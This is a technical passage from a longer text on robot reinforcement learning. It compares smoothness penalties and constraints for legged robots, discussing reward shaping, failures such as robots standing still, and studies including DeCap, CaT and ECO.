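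"Equivalent" means only that a suitable weight exists, so the engineer still has to find it. In the first example, the right weight is 1 for a limit of 4, but 2 for a limit of 1. If a change of ground raises the return curve from $4\sqrt{c}$ to $6\sqrt{c}$, the cost at a weight of 1 rises from 4 to 9, and keeping the cost at 4 requires a weight of 1.5. The engineer can find the right weight only by training policies near the limit, either in repeated runs or with a multiplier that adjusts automatically.

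When the return curve bends smoothly, as in that example, the search works and a penalty can do everything an average limit does. With the three policies, the search never ends, because a weight of 0.66 gives a cost of 8, a weight of 0.67 gives a cost of 2, and no weight in between gives 5.

If a tiny change in the weight makes the motion jump from too rough to too gentle, the trade-off curve may have a dent, although variation between training runs can look the same. Repeating the runs would help tell the two apart. If the jump persists, penalizing only the jerk above the limit or using a damped multiplier is a better next step than trying another weight. The trade-off curves of legged robots plausibly have such dents because these robots change gait abruptly, but none of these papers reports a measured curve of jerk against task reward on a robot.

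## How penalties and limits can spoil the main task

Adding a penalty or a limit to make a robot move more smoothly can sometimes lose most of the task reward, though engineers usually expect to lose only a little. Robots have learned to stand still, to wait until the last second before moving, and to stop in front of stairs that a differently trained copy could climb. A theorem from 1999 implies that any smoothness term that is effective also carries this risk.

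### Additions that never change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which terms an engineer can add to a reward without changing the best policy. Such a term has to be a difference in potential:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ gives every state $s$ a number, for example minus the distance to the goal, and $s'$ is the next state. The robot gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays it back when it leaves. Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel:

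$$\sum_t \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on the starting state $s_0$, so every policy receives the same amount and their ranking stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) notes that this holds regardless of how actions change the state, so an engineer can rely on it even if the simulator's friction is wrong.

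Ng and colleagues also proved that any other addition, apart from one that rescales the whole reward, may change the best policy unless the engineer knows more about the environment. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal. Suppose the engineer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward and a move back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle can score more by circling than by arriving. With a potential, the move back would also lose the 3 points. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this happen in 1998, when their simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

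A smoothness penalty fails the same test. If a joint swings out and returns to its original position, speed and command, the potential terms add up to zero (ignoring discounting), but a penalty on jerk or action rate accumulates throughout the motion. An engineer could rewrite the penalty as a potential, so that the robot loses reward as its motion gets rougher and regains it as the motion gets smoother, but the best policy would then be exactly as rough as before. The penalty is useful only if it changes the best policy, so the important question is how much task reward that change loses.

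The theorem leaves open the possibility that a penalty may not change the best policy in some tasks. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that are harmless in a given task. A light penalty may well be one of them if the best policy is already smooth.

Potentials can help in practice when terms are only meant as hints. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run. They added terms for an upright torso, body height and leg symmetry, first as ordinary rewards and then as potentials. They left action rate and torque as plain penalties. When they raised the weights of the ordinary posture terms, the robot gave up some of its other reward to hold the posture. The upright-torso term did the most harm because a running robot's torso naturally leans and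 sways. The potential versions were much less sensitive to changes in weight across a hundredfold range.

Jeon and colleagues had to leave the discount factor out of the potential terms to keep training stable, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't strictly apply to their robot. The potentials also affected its gait. Without any posture terms, the robot ran with its legs turned inward, and both versions of those terms corrected this. The theorem covers only the optimal policy, which training usually doesn't reach.

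### When standing still scores higher

A penalty can change which policy is best. In an invented example, a robot can walk, which earns a task reward of 1 per step with a roughness of 0.6, or stand still, which earns 0.3 with no roughness. It can also walk with its joints rattling, which tracks the commanded speed slightly better than ordinary walking.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Roughness | Score, weight 0.02 | Score, weight 0.5 | Score, weight 1.2 |
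|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rattling walk | 1.05 | 2.0 | 1.01 | 0.05 | −1.35 |
| Walk | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Stand still | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Standing still scores higher than walking when $0.3 > 1 - 0.6w$, or at any weight $w$ above about 1.17. A roughness limit of zero also makes the robot stand still, because no other behaviour satisfies it. At weights below about 0.036, the rattling walk scores highest, with 5% more task reward but more than three times the roughness.

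The robot walks normally at any weight between those two. The upper weight is more than thirty times the lower, and a similarly wide range might explain why Kim and colleagues could use one smoothness weight on seven robots. But the range depends on the terrain. If rough ground doubles the roughness of walking to 1.2, standing still earns more reward than walking at any weight above 0.58, so a robot with a weight of 1 would walk on smooth ground but stop when it reached rough ground.

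The weight $w$ also limits how much task reward the penalty can cause the robot to lose. If training finds the policy with the highest penalised score, that policy loses at most $w$ units of task reward, compared with any other policy, for each unit of roughness it avoids. Otherwise, the other policy would score higher. At a weight of 1.2, standing still avoids 0.6 units of roughness compared with walking, so it can lose at most 0.72 units of task reward, and it actually loses 0.70.

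A per-step limit has no such ceiling. Lowering it from 0.60 to 0.59 forbids walking altogether and costs the same 0.70.

The usual way of scoring speed can give a robot a sizeable reward for standing still. Jeon and colleagues use $e^{-(v-c)^2/0.5}$, where $v$ is the robot's speed and $c$ is the commanded speed. If the command is 0.78 m/s, a stationary robot gets 30% of the full reward. If the command is 3 m/s, it gets almost nothing, but starting to move slowly would add almost nothing, so even a light penalty can keep it from moving.

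### Robots that stopped or waited

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) reports an example with the Unitree A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot. The reward had one term for moving forward, worth up to 7 points per step, and nine penalties, including ones for joint speed, changes in torque and sudden changes in the force on the feet. When all these terms were used from the start of training, the simulated robot learned to stay in place.

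The size of the penalties makes this easy to believe. The foot-force penalty multiplies the squared change in force by 0.02. If the forces are in newtons, a foot that takes on a quarter of the robot's weight within a single step incurs a penalty of about 17 points, more than twice what the robot can earn by moving forward. An untrained robot stumbles constantly, so it can avoid large penalties by keeping its feet still.

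This differs from the invented example, where standing still was the best policy. Kumar and colleagues started with very small penalties and raised them gradually, and the A1 learned to walk and kept walking as the penalties grew. This suggests that walking also scored well under the heavier penalties, but that training with them from the start hadn't found it. A reward curriculum can fix this kind of failure.

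Like penalties, the tracking reward can make a robot timid. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes a simulated robot that never got across an obstacle when its tracking reward was exponential, as in the formula above. A common fix is to reward progress towards a position, but this robot couldn't measure its position, so it instead got a bonus whenever its forward speed was within a band around the commanded speed.

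Discounting can also distort the task. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues gave a four-legged ANYmal robot six seconds to reach a target and rewarded it only for its position in the final second. They penalised joint acceleration, abrupt commands and other unwanted motion throughout. The robot learned to wait and then sprint, because later penalties count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a penalty four seconds into the run counts for only 13% as much as one at the start, so the robot can move several times more roughly at the end and still score better. To discourage waiting, Rudin and colleagues added a penalty for moving slower than 0.1 m/s while more than half a metre from the target.

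They argue that their task reward conflicts less with the penalties than speed tracking does. A robot that must hold 1 m/s loses reward whenever it slows down smoothly, while a robot that only has to arrive can choose the smoothest route and gait. With the same penalty weights, their robot crossed 1.2 m gaps with at least 95% success and climbed stairs with 40 cm steps. A robot trained to track speed managed 0.15 m gaps and 22 cm steps.

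These gains can't all come from removing the conflict with the penalties, since jumping a gap at constant speed is hard whatever the penalties are. Some of the conflict also remains. A robot that starts 3 m from its target and never moves still gets a tenth of the full task reward, so large enough penalties would keep it there. The approach also made training less stable, enough that changing the random seed could make a run fail.

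### When ending the episode scores higher

Engineers usually stop a simulated run when the robot falls, to save computing time. The robot can therefore avoid further penalties by falling. If an untrained robot loses 0.2 points per step and the discount factor is 0.99, its total discounted loss is 20 points if it stays upright indefinitely, but only 3.6 if it falls after 20 steps.

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) gives a simulated four-legged robot 0.05 points for every time step it survives, because with quadratic penalties the robot might otherwise learn to end the run as quickly as possible. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plots this problem for a pole-balancing task, where early termination combined with negative rewards creates a false optimum in which the controller lets the pole fall. Survival bonuses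 were already common by then, but the paper argues that earlier work had not emphasised the danger enough.

A survival bonus can bring back the standing-still problem, though. With a weight of 1, walking scores 0.4 per step and standing 0.3. If the walking robot falls once every 500 steps on average (ten seconds at 50 steps a second) and the discount factor is 0.99, walking is worth about 33 points and standing 30. A survival bonus of 1 point per step raises walking to 117 but standing to 130, because the standing robot never risks losing the bonus by falling.

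Another fix is to replace any negative total reward with zero. *Shape Your Body* (2026) does this before adding a survival bonus, in a reward that includes an action-rate penalty. The robot then no longer gains by falling, but the penalties also stop working whenever they exceed the task reward, which leaves the roughest policies with the weakest incentive to move smoothly. Totals of −1 and −10 both become zero, so reducing violent shaking to mild shaking does not immediately raise the reward.

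### How people choose reward numbers

The best evidence on how engineers make these mistakes comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). Of the 24 experienced reinforcement learning practitioners surveyed, 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

They then watched 30 people design one. Most were doctoral students, and the rest included master's students, undergraduates and a postdoctoral researcher. The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated animal had to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants chose a training algorithm, its settings and four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They had an hour, and the ten best would earn a bonus of $10.

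Only 47% of participants chose reward values for which the best policy did the task wherever the food and water were. When the two were in neighbouring corners, 83% chose values that worked. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, to reward partial progress. The best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever, much as the robot can earn 0.3 by standing still.

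Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to how people think about rewards. They found that 83% of participants ranked the states from best to worst and gave each a number to match its rank. Only 30% remarked that the points add up over time, although training maximises the sum. Nearly all (97%) gave points for partial progress, even though every available algorithm could learn the task without those points.

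Booth and colleagues also tested whether a good reward stays good when the training method changes. They trained on 5,196 rewards with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and the two rankings of those rewards were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Of the 22 participants they could assess, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test made it easy to count a participant's choice as a mistake, because a better result with any one of the three algorithms was enough, and the researchers had replaced the participants' own algorithms and settings.

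Nobody in the study tuned a smoothness penalty or trained a robot, and the participants had an hour, while robot engineers may take months. But they chose only four numbers, whereas a walking robot's reward often has ten or more weights. The study also made no comparison with limits. People who choose limits by trial and error could make similar mistakes, although an acceleration limit keeps the same meaning when the algorithm changes.

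### Limits that don't fit the terrain

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested what happens when a limit suits one kind of ground and not another. They built an obstacle course for the Solo-12 robot with stairs, a slope and a 24 cm platform about as high as the robot's body. Besides safety and smoothness limits, they used style limits to make the walk look natural. These kept the body within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of horizontal and the hips close to their normal angle, and controlled how long each foot stayed in the air.

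The first set of policies had style limits everywhere. The second and third had them only on flat ground, which the training program detected from how much the terrain height varied around the robot. The third also treated following the commanded speed as a constraint instead of a reward. The team trained each version four times and tested each policy on the real robot with ten attempts per obstacle. Each cell below gives the success rate, then the share of time that at least one joint exceeded its torque limit.

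| Obstacle | Style limits everywhere | Flat ground only, speed as reward | Flat ground only, speed as constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, facing forward | 50.0%, 2.5% | 100.0%, 0.08% | 97.5%, 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 40.0%, 4.8% | 42.5%, 0.3% | 85.0%, 1.8% |
| Slope | 30.0%, 2.0% | 97.5%, 0.3% | 95.0%, 1.2% |
| Platform | 17.5%, 5.4% | 77.5%, 1.1% | 85.0%, 3.4% |
| Average | 34.4%, 3.7% | 79.4%, 0.5% | 90.6%, 1.7% |

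Applying the style limits everywhere cut the average success rate from 79.4% to 34.4%. One reason is that the limits interfere with climbing, which Chane-Sane and colleagues say requires the robot to tilt its body and lift its shoulders. Tilting a 40 cm body by 0.1 radians raises the front by only 4 cm, and the platform is 24 cm high.

Torque violations were also seven times as common with the unsuitable style limits. CaT counts only the worst violation at each step, so a robot that has to break its posture limit to climb may lose nothing more by also exceeding its torque limit. This could explain part of the increase.

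This experiment tested limits on posture and gait. All three versions also applied smoothness limits everywhere, and the robot could still climb. However, the smoothness limits were loose, and a tight acceleration limit taken from a gentle walk could interfere with climbing in the same way.

Limits are infeasible when no policy can satisfy all of them, and the result then depends on the training method. Suppose sensor noise gives the robot in the invented example a roughness of at least 0.05, even when standing, and the engineer sets an average limit of 0.03. With a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty weight rises after every round because the robot always violates the limit. Once the weight passes about 1.27, the robot stops walking but still exceeds the limit, so the weight keeps rising. An adaptive log barrier would instead relax the limit to a level the robot can meet, which may let the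 robot keep doing its task but leaves the original limit unmet.

### Refusing the stairs

On the sideways stairs, the style limits made little difference, with success rates of 40.0% and 42.5%. Chane-Sane and colleagues report that the robot with speed as a reward often did not attempt these stairs. They were probably the riskiest part of the course, because the height map gave the robot less information about what lay ahead when it moved sideways.

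Limits can make a robot refuse a task, much as penalties can make it stand still. For example, a robot might earn 1 point per time step by walking and 0.3 by waiting, with no penalties and a discount factor of 0.99. Waiting is worth 30 points in total and breaks no limits. Walking would be worth 100 without violations, but each violation cancels a share of all later reward. If stairs take a long time to cross and cause violations that cancel 25% of future reward at about one time step in eleven, walking is worth only about as much as waiting.

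When speed tracking is a constraint, a robot that waits violates it whenever its speed is more than 0.2 m/s off the commanded speed. Success on the sideways stairs rose to 85.0%, but torque violations rose from 0.3% to 1.8% of the time. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that this version tried more unsafe movements during training to satisfy the speed constraint. Some of the increase may also come from attempting the stairs more often, since a robot that stands in front of them hardly strains its motors.

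### Lost exploration and used-up allowances

Strict limits can also stop a robot from learning movements that it could eventually perform within them. A robot learning to climb will hit its shins and jerk its legs long before it climbs cleanly. If those early attempts lose all their reward, nothing rewards it for continuing to try. With CaT, the robot learned nothing on flat ground when every limit was strict, and DeCap's training collapsed when its barrier started too early. The usual fix is to tighten the limits gradually, as Kumar and colleagues did with their penalties.

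A limit that is too loose causes a subtler problem, because nothing encourages the robot to stay well below it. In the invented example, suppose the limit on average roughness is 0.8. Walking has a roughness of only 0.6, so the robot can rattle for a seventh of the time without exceeding the limit. The best policy within the limit does this because it earns 0.7% more task reward, even though it makes the motion a third rougher. A penalty with any weight above 0.036 would prevent the rattling.

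Kiemel and Kröger's robot arm reached exactly its maximum position and speed in this way. The task required this, and the limits applied to commands that the controller could calculate exactly. A policy that learns to stay within a limit in simulation has less protection. Suppose its peak acceleration averages 98% of the limit, and differences between the simulator and the robot make the peaks vary with a standard deviation of about 5% of the limit. About a third of the peaks will then exceed the limit. If the peaks average 90% of the limit, only about 2% will exceed it. Engineers can get this margin by training with a limit somewhat below the one they need.

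### Which failures are easier to notice and repair

A robot that stands still is easy to spot on video but can be hard to spot on a training chart. In the invented example, at a penalty weight of 1.2, the total score rises from 0.28 to 0.30 when the robot stops walking, which looks like progress even though the task reward falls from 1 to 0.3. Plotting the task reward separately shows the failure. The fix is to lower the weight or, if training just hasn't found the walk, to raise it gradually.

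Partial losses are harder to detect. If a penalty makes a robot walk 10% slower than it could, the engineer can't tell from the reward that 10% is too much. The engineer would have to train another policy with a lighter penalty and compare the two.

Limits make some failures easier to diagnose. If a limit is infeasible, the policy keeps violating it, and if each constraint has its own multiplier, the one that keeps rising shows which limit is infeasible. A policy that moves as roughly as the limit allows is also easy to recognise, because its logged values cluster just below the limit.

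A record of violations doesn't reveal a neglected task, however. On the sideways stairs, the version of the robot that often refused had the fewest torque violations of the three, so an engineer who checked only the limits would have picked it as the best. The success rate shows the problem at once, and Bohez and colleagues' method builds that check into training by setting a minimum level of task performance.

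Either kind of failure can appear after an unrelated change. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that as reinforcement learning systems become more capable, their behaviour can shift suddenly at some threshold, and performance on the real goal drops sharply. For example, a larger network might learn to exploit a smoothness term that a smaller one did not. Task testing is therefore worth repeating after a change to the network or the training algorithm, even if the weights and limits stay the same.

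## Measured comparisons of smoothness and task performance

Any penalty or limit will make a robot move more smoothly if it is strict enough, so a smoothness figure means little without a measure of task performance. The useful comparison is between policies that do the task equally well. Among studies of smoothness limits, Panchal and colleagues come closest to this comparison. They replaced the smoothness penalties in a humanoid's reward with limits on its motion, then compared the result with policies that kept the penalties, in simulation and on a physical robot. Most other groups that report gains from limits applied them to joint speed, energy use or unsafe positions.

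### Separate limits for arms and legs

The robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, had to walk at the speed and turning rate the operator commanded. Panchal and colleagues argue that its legs must react quickly to uneven ground, while its upper body should stay steady so that the robot can see clearly and carry things. They divided the joints into two groups and gave each group its own limits.

| Quantity | Limit for shoulders, elbows and wrists | Limit for hips, knees, ankles and waist |
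|---|---|---|
| Action rate (rad/s) | 5 | 20 |
| Joint acceleration (rad/s²) | 20 | 600 |
| Joint torque (N·m) | 4 | 20 |
| Joint speed (rad/s) | 1.5 | 10 |

They chose these numbers by recording how an existing policy moved. They set the leg limits near the observed range so that the legs could keep reacting as before. They set the arm limits towards the low end of the arms' range because they considered most arm motion that wasn't needed for balance to be oscillation. The arm limits therefore depend on both the measurements and a decision that the arms should move much less than they did. An engineer could have built the same decision into a penalty.

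The reward kept some terms that encourage steadiness, including penalties on the body's angular velocity and on joints leaving their default positions. It had no penalty on action rate or acceleration.

Panchal and colleagues compared DeCap with five baselines. Two were reward penalties. One penalizes the change in the action from one step to the next, and the other, from an earlier humanoid project, also penalizes the second difference of the action. The third baseline was LCP, which they class as a constraint method although it penalizes the policy's sensitivity during training. The other two were CaT, with the leg limits applied to every joint, and their reproduction of the log-barrier method that Kim and colleagues used. They trained every policy with three random seeds and tested it on flat simulated ground, in five batches of 256 robots for 1,000 steps each.

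| Method | Arms, action rate | Arms, acceleration | Legs, action rate | Legs, acceleration | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter penalty | 4.57 | 19.36 | 11.99 | 44.61 | 39.0 |
| Fuller penalty | 1.72 | 7.32 | 5.92 | 16.82 | 36.0 |
| LCP | 1.76 | 8.42 | 8.75 | 31.96 | 30.7 |
| CaT | 1.63 | 7.19 | 6.70 | 25.80 | 34.2 |
| Log barrier | 1.57 | 7.87 | 9.06 | 35.35 | 32.0 |
| DeCap without its barrier | 0.83 | 4.00 | 5.99 | 17.13 | Not reported |
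| DeCap | 0.65 | 3.80 | 5.02 | 14.13 | 35.0 |

The task return covers only the reward for following the commanded speed, which all the policies share. Compared with the fuller penalty, DeCap cut the arms' action rate by 62% and their acceleration by 48%, and it cut both by about 15% for the legs. Its task return was 3% lower, and its average speed error was the same, at 0.30 m/s. Panchal and colleagues say that DeCap had the lowest value on every measure for both groups of joints, but the legs used slightly more energy than with the fuller penalty (6.90 against 6.87).

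The older constraint methods did not beat the fuller penalty overall. On the arms, their results were all close to the penalty's. On the legs, CaT's average acceleration was 53% higher than the penalty's and the log barrier's was more than twice as high, and both policies had a lower task return. One likely reason is that the leg limits are loose and don't restrict shaking below 600 rad/s².

The policy with the fuller penalty also stayed within the limits nearly as often as DeCap did, although its training never used those limits. The figures below are the percentages of steps in which at least one joint exceeded its limit.

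| Method | Arms, acceleration | Legs, acceleration | Arms, action rate | Legs, action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller penalty | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| CaT | 0.31% | 0.18% | 1.43% | 0.25% |
| Log barrier | 0.89% | 3.22% | 0.15% | 1.22% |
| DeCap | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.13% |

Testing the finished robots only against these limits would have shown little difference between DeCap and the fuller penalty, even though DeCap's arms moved half as abruptly on average.

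The averages are suitable for comparing methods with one another but not for comparing a method with its limit, because they probably combine several joints. With the lighter penalty, the arms' average acceleration was 19.36 rad/s², just under the limit of 20, yet an arm joint exceeded that limit in only 7.9% of steps. This would be odd if 19.36 described a typical joint.

### What the separate limits contributed

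DeCap differs from the fuller penalty at least in using limits and in treating the arms more strictly than the legs. The table arranges the results by these two choices to show which one they can test. Each cell gives the action rate of the arms, then of the legs.

| | Same treatment for the whole body | Stricter treatment for the arms |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | 1.72, 5.92 | Not tested |
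| Limits, without an early barrier | 1.63, 6.70 | 0.83, 5.99 |

Replacing the penalty with limits, applied uniformly to the whole body, hardly changed the smoothness of the arms and made the legs somewhat rougher. Tightening the limits on the arms then halved their action rate. About four-fifths of DeCap's total improvement on the arms came before the barrier was added.

The missing policy is one with a heavier penalty on the arms than on the legs. It would need only one more weight, and there is good reason to expect it to help. As Panchal and colleagues write the fuller penalty, its first term is the length of a vector that holds the change in every joint's command. Suppose the legs' part of that vector has a length of 5.92 and the arms' part 1.72, as in the measured averages. The whole vector then has a length of

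$$\sqrt{5.92^2 + 1.72^2} \approx 6.16.$$

Reducing the legs' part by a small amount lowers the penalty by 96% of that amount, because 5.92/6.16 = 0.96. Reducing the arms' part by the same amount lowers it by only 28%. The legs' larger part therefore weakens the incentive to smooth the arms' motion, and a separate penalty for the arms would remove this effect.

The experiment shows that strict limits on the arms work, but it can't show that they work better than penalties. Panchal and colleagues argue that whole-body methods let the policy trade smoothness in one part of the body for task return in another. That is a reason to treat the parts separately, whether with penalty weights or limits.

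Even without its barrier, DeCap differs from CaT in more than its tighter arm limits. For a leg violation a quarter as large as the largest recent one, CaT with a maximum probability of 0.25 cancels about 6% of future reward. DeCap starts from that maximum and adds to it, cancelling 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 44%. Both methods used the same leg limits, yet the legs' average acceleration fell from 25.80 with CaT to 17.13 with DeCap. The larger cancellation probably explains some of that drop, although calmer arm motion may also have disturbed the legs less.

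The barrier's effect is similarly ambiguous. Adding the barrier cut the arms' action rate by a further 22% and the legs' by 16%, but it also makes the limits stricter in practice because it begins at 70% of each limit. To separate the two effects, the team could have trained a version without the barrier and with every limit 30% lower.

### How the barrier settings affect walking

Panchal and colleagues also varied the barrier's starting point and the exponent that controls its shape. The violation columns again show percentages of steps.

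| Version | Arms, acceleration violations | Legs, action-rate violations | Speed error (m/s) | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins at 90%, exponent 2 | 0.16% | 0.19% | 0.30 | 37.2 |
| Begins at 70%, exponent 2 (standard) | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.30 | 35.0 |
| Begins at 70%, exponent 3 | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.35 | 35.0 |
| Begins at 70%, exponent 6 | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.38 | 34.5 |
| Begins at 50%, exponent 2 | 3.50% | 0.82% | 0.40 | 27.5 |

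A higher exponent reduced violations but made walking less accurate. Raising it from 2 to 6 increased the speed error by 27%. Starting the barrier at half the limit, as an engineer might do for extra safety, ruined training. The robot did worse on every measure in the table and violated its arm limits 35 times as often as with the standard setting. Panchal and colleagues list sensitivity to the exponent and the need to choose the limits by hand as limitations.

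The version that begins at 90% has violation rates close to those of the fuller penalty, and its task return is 3% higher (37.2 against 36.0). This is the best evidence in the experiment that limits can give better task performance at similar roughness, but it is thin because Panchal and colleagues give no spread for the returns. They also give no average action rate or acceleration for this version, so "similar roughness" refers only to how often the robot broke the limits.

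### The same policies on a physical humanoid

For the hardware tests, the team chose one policy of each type, the fuller penalty and CaT, because these had the fewest violations in simulation. Each robot walked the same routes three times.

| Method | Arms, action rate | Arms, acceleration | Legs, action rate | Legs, acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaT | 0.27 | 3.77 | 1.10 | 11.20 |
| Fuller penalty | 0.25 | 3.82 | 1.04 | 11.37 |
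| DeCap | 0.10 | 1.75 | 1.03 | 10.72 |

The hardware results mostly matched those from simulation. Compared with the fuller penalty, DeCap reduced the arms' action rate by 60% and their acceleration by 54%. The acceleration result is firmer because its standard deviations were below 0.2 for both policies, while those for action rate were about 0.1 and overlapped. The legs' action rate was essentially unchanged, falling by 1%, but the legs used 27% less energy. CaT's leg motion was clearly rougher than the fuller penalty's in simulation but about as smooth on hardware.

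All the action rates on hardware were several times lower than in simulation, even though the policies were the same. Real robots usually move more roughly than simulated ones, so the hardware routes were probably gentler.

The team then walked the robot over five kinds of ground, with three trials on each, and measured how fast its head, torso and right wrist rotated. Each cell gives the root-mean-square rotation speed, in rad/s, of the head, then the wrist.

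| Ground | CaT | Fuller penalty | DeCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor carpet | 0.54, 0.59 | 0.40, 0.51 | 0.28, 0.41 |
| Grass | 0.70, 0.81 | 0.60, 0.63 | 0.44, 0.42 |
| Gravel | 0.62, 0.69 | 0.61, 0.68 | 0.56, 0.56 |
| Slopes | 0.57, 0.69 | 0.53, 0.59 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| Inverse slopes | 0.58, 0.63 | 0.59, 0.65 | 0.54, 0.49 |

DeCap was the steadiest method on every surface. The wrist rotated 18% to 33% less than with the fuller penalty, which makes sense because the wrist is at the end of the arm and DeCap restricts every joint leading to it. The head was much steadier on carpet and grass, but improved by less than 10% on the other three surfaces. On gravel, the standard deviations were 0.3 to 0.4, several times the difference between the methods, so three trials aren't enough to rank them.

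Panchal and colleagues' robot walked on all five terrains with one set of limits. The policy with the fuller penalty also walked on all five with one fixed set of weights, but less steadily, on carpet as well as on rough ground. The researchers conclude that one set of limits works across different terrains and saves engineers from retuning a reward, but the tests don't show that penalty weights need retuning for each terrain.

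The team also tested the robot with a 1.2 kg load, which none of the policies had carried in training, attached to its right hand. With DeCap, the robot finished every run unaided, but with the comparison policy, an operator had to step in to keep it stable. Panchal and colleagues don't say how many runs needed help. If the result holds up, it matters more than any of the averages, because it means calmer arms helped the robot do something useful.

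### Limits on commands and joint speed

In earlier work on a four-legged robot with wheels on its feet, *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) required each joint's commanded angle to change no faster than 3 rad/s, half the joint's speed limit of 6 rad/s. This was far stricter than the 80 rad/s that Chane-Sane and colleagues allowed on Solo-12. A second limit, on how much the commanded speed could change, was looser, since a command could still go from a standstill to the full 3 rad/s in a single step. Alongside these limits, they kept a small penalty on joint speed and acceleration in the reward.

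Lee and colleagues compared this robot with one that had penalties on the same quantities, and reported that the constrained version broke its limits less often. But the two versions measured roughness differently. The penalty squared every change in the command, including small ones, while the constraint counted only the part above a threshold. A fixed-weight reward penalty could use the same threshold, so the threshold may explain more of the difference than constrained training does.

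Lee and colleagues' comparison of algorithms is more detailed but does not cover smoothness. They simulated an ANYmal C, another four-legged robot, on flat ground and limited only its joint speeds. They tried most of the algorithms five times, with different settings, and published every attempt. The table shows a selection.

| Method and attempt | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 24.96 | 533 |
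| P3O, weight 1 | 25.23 | 62 |
| P3O, weight 10 | 25.19 | 5.2 |
| P3O, weight 120 | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| N-P3O, weight 1 | 24.13 | 0.49 |
| Lagrange multiplier, first attempt | 1.69 | 0.02 |
| Lagrange multiplier, fifth attempt | 23.68 | 0.99 |
| Log barrier, third attempt | 24.67 | 1.33 |

The robot could nearly eliminate its constraint violations while losing about 3% of its reward, a loss no larger than the variation between episodes. Lee and colleagues chose N-P3O because it had the fewest violations and worked on the first attempt.

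But the two P3O methods are very close to ordinary penalties here. Lee and colleagues set the limit to zero and the cost can't be negative, so the excess that P3O penalizes, with a fixed weight $\kappa$, is simply the cost:

$$J_r - \kappa \max(0,\; J_c - 0) = J_r - \kappa J_c.$$

N-P3O rescales the reward and cost signals to a similar size, which is why a weight of 1 was enough. The method that adapts its weight did worst at first, and the robot earned almost no reward. With a limit of zero, almost any violation raises the weight and nothing lowers it. In this test, a fixed penalty on the violation itself did as well as any other method for violations that a robot can nearly always avoid.

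### Limits on energy

The most thorough search for a penalty weight comes from a study of energy use, in which Huang and colleagues trained BRUCE, a 70 cm, 4.8 kg humanoid, to walk with a method called ECO. ECO uses Lagrange multipliers to limit the energy the motors use and to keep the robot's left and right sides symmetrical. The reward still included a smoothness penalty on the first and second differences of the action, with a fixed weight of 0.002.

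The comparison policies had the energy term in the reward instead, with nine weights between 0.001 and 0.1 and training results averaged over ten random seeds. Low weights didn't save enough energy, and high weights made the robot fall. The constrained policy met its limit of 60 joules for a 24-second walk and stayed upright. On the physical robot, it used about 2.3 times less energy than the policy with an energy penalty.

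Nine weights and ten seeds make this a much stronger penalty baseline than the one in the DeCap experiment, but the two policies still differ in other ways. ECO discounts energy costs by a factor of 0.90 per step, so at 100 steps a second the constraint mainly covers the next tenth of a second. A penalty inside the reward is discounted by the reward's factor of 0.994, so it mainly covers about the next 1.7 seconds. The symmetry requirement was also a constraint in one policy and a fixed-weight penalty in the other. Either difference could have affected how reliably the robot learned to walk.

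Huang and colleagues also tested P3O with a fixed weight of 1 on each constraint. It met both limits and used about as much energy as ECO, but took longer to train. P3O has a threshold but no adaptive multiplier, so here too most of the benefit may have come from the threshold.

In one study, the energy-limited robot was seen to step more lightly and shake its body less, but the study was not designed to measure smoothness. The energy limit had to change with the task. It was 60 joules for walking at 0.1 m/s, 70 at 0.15 m/s and 80 at 0.2 m/s, and each search for a limit took around four hours.

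They also found that training became less reliable as they added constraints, including the larger sets that Kim and colleagues and Lee and colleagues had used on other robots. They suspect that a humanoid has fewer ways of walking that satisfy all the constraints at once. Kim and colleagues did train a two-legged robot with eleven constraints, but only in simulation.

In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025) minimize energy use without choosing a weight or a limit for it. Their method adjusts each training update so that saving energy doesn't interfere with the task. If it worked as well for action rate or jerk, it would suit engineers who want the smoothest motion possible without reducing task performance, and it would be a useful third method to compare with penalties and limits.

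### Totals and single moments in robot hands

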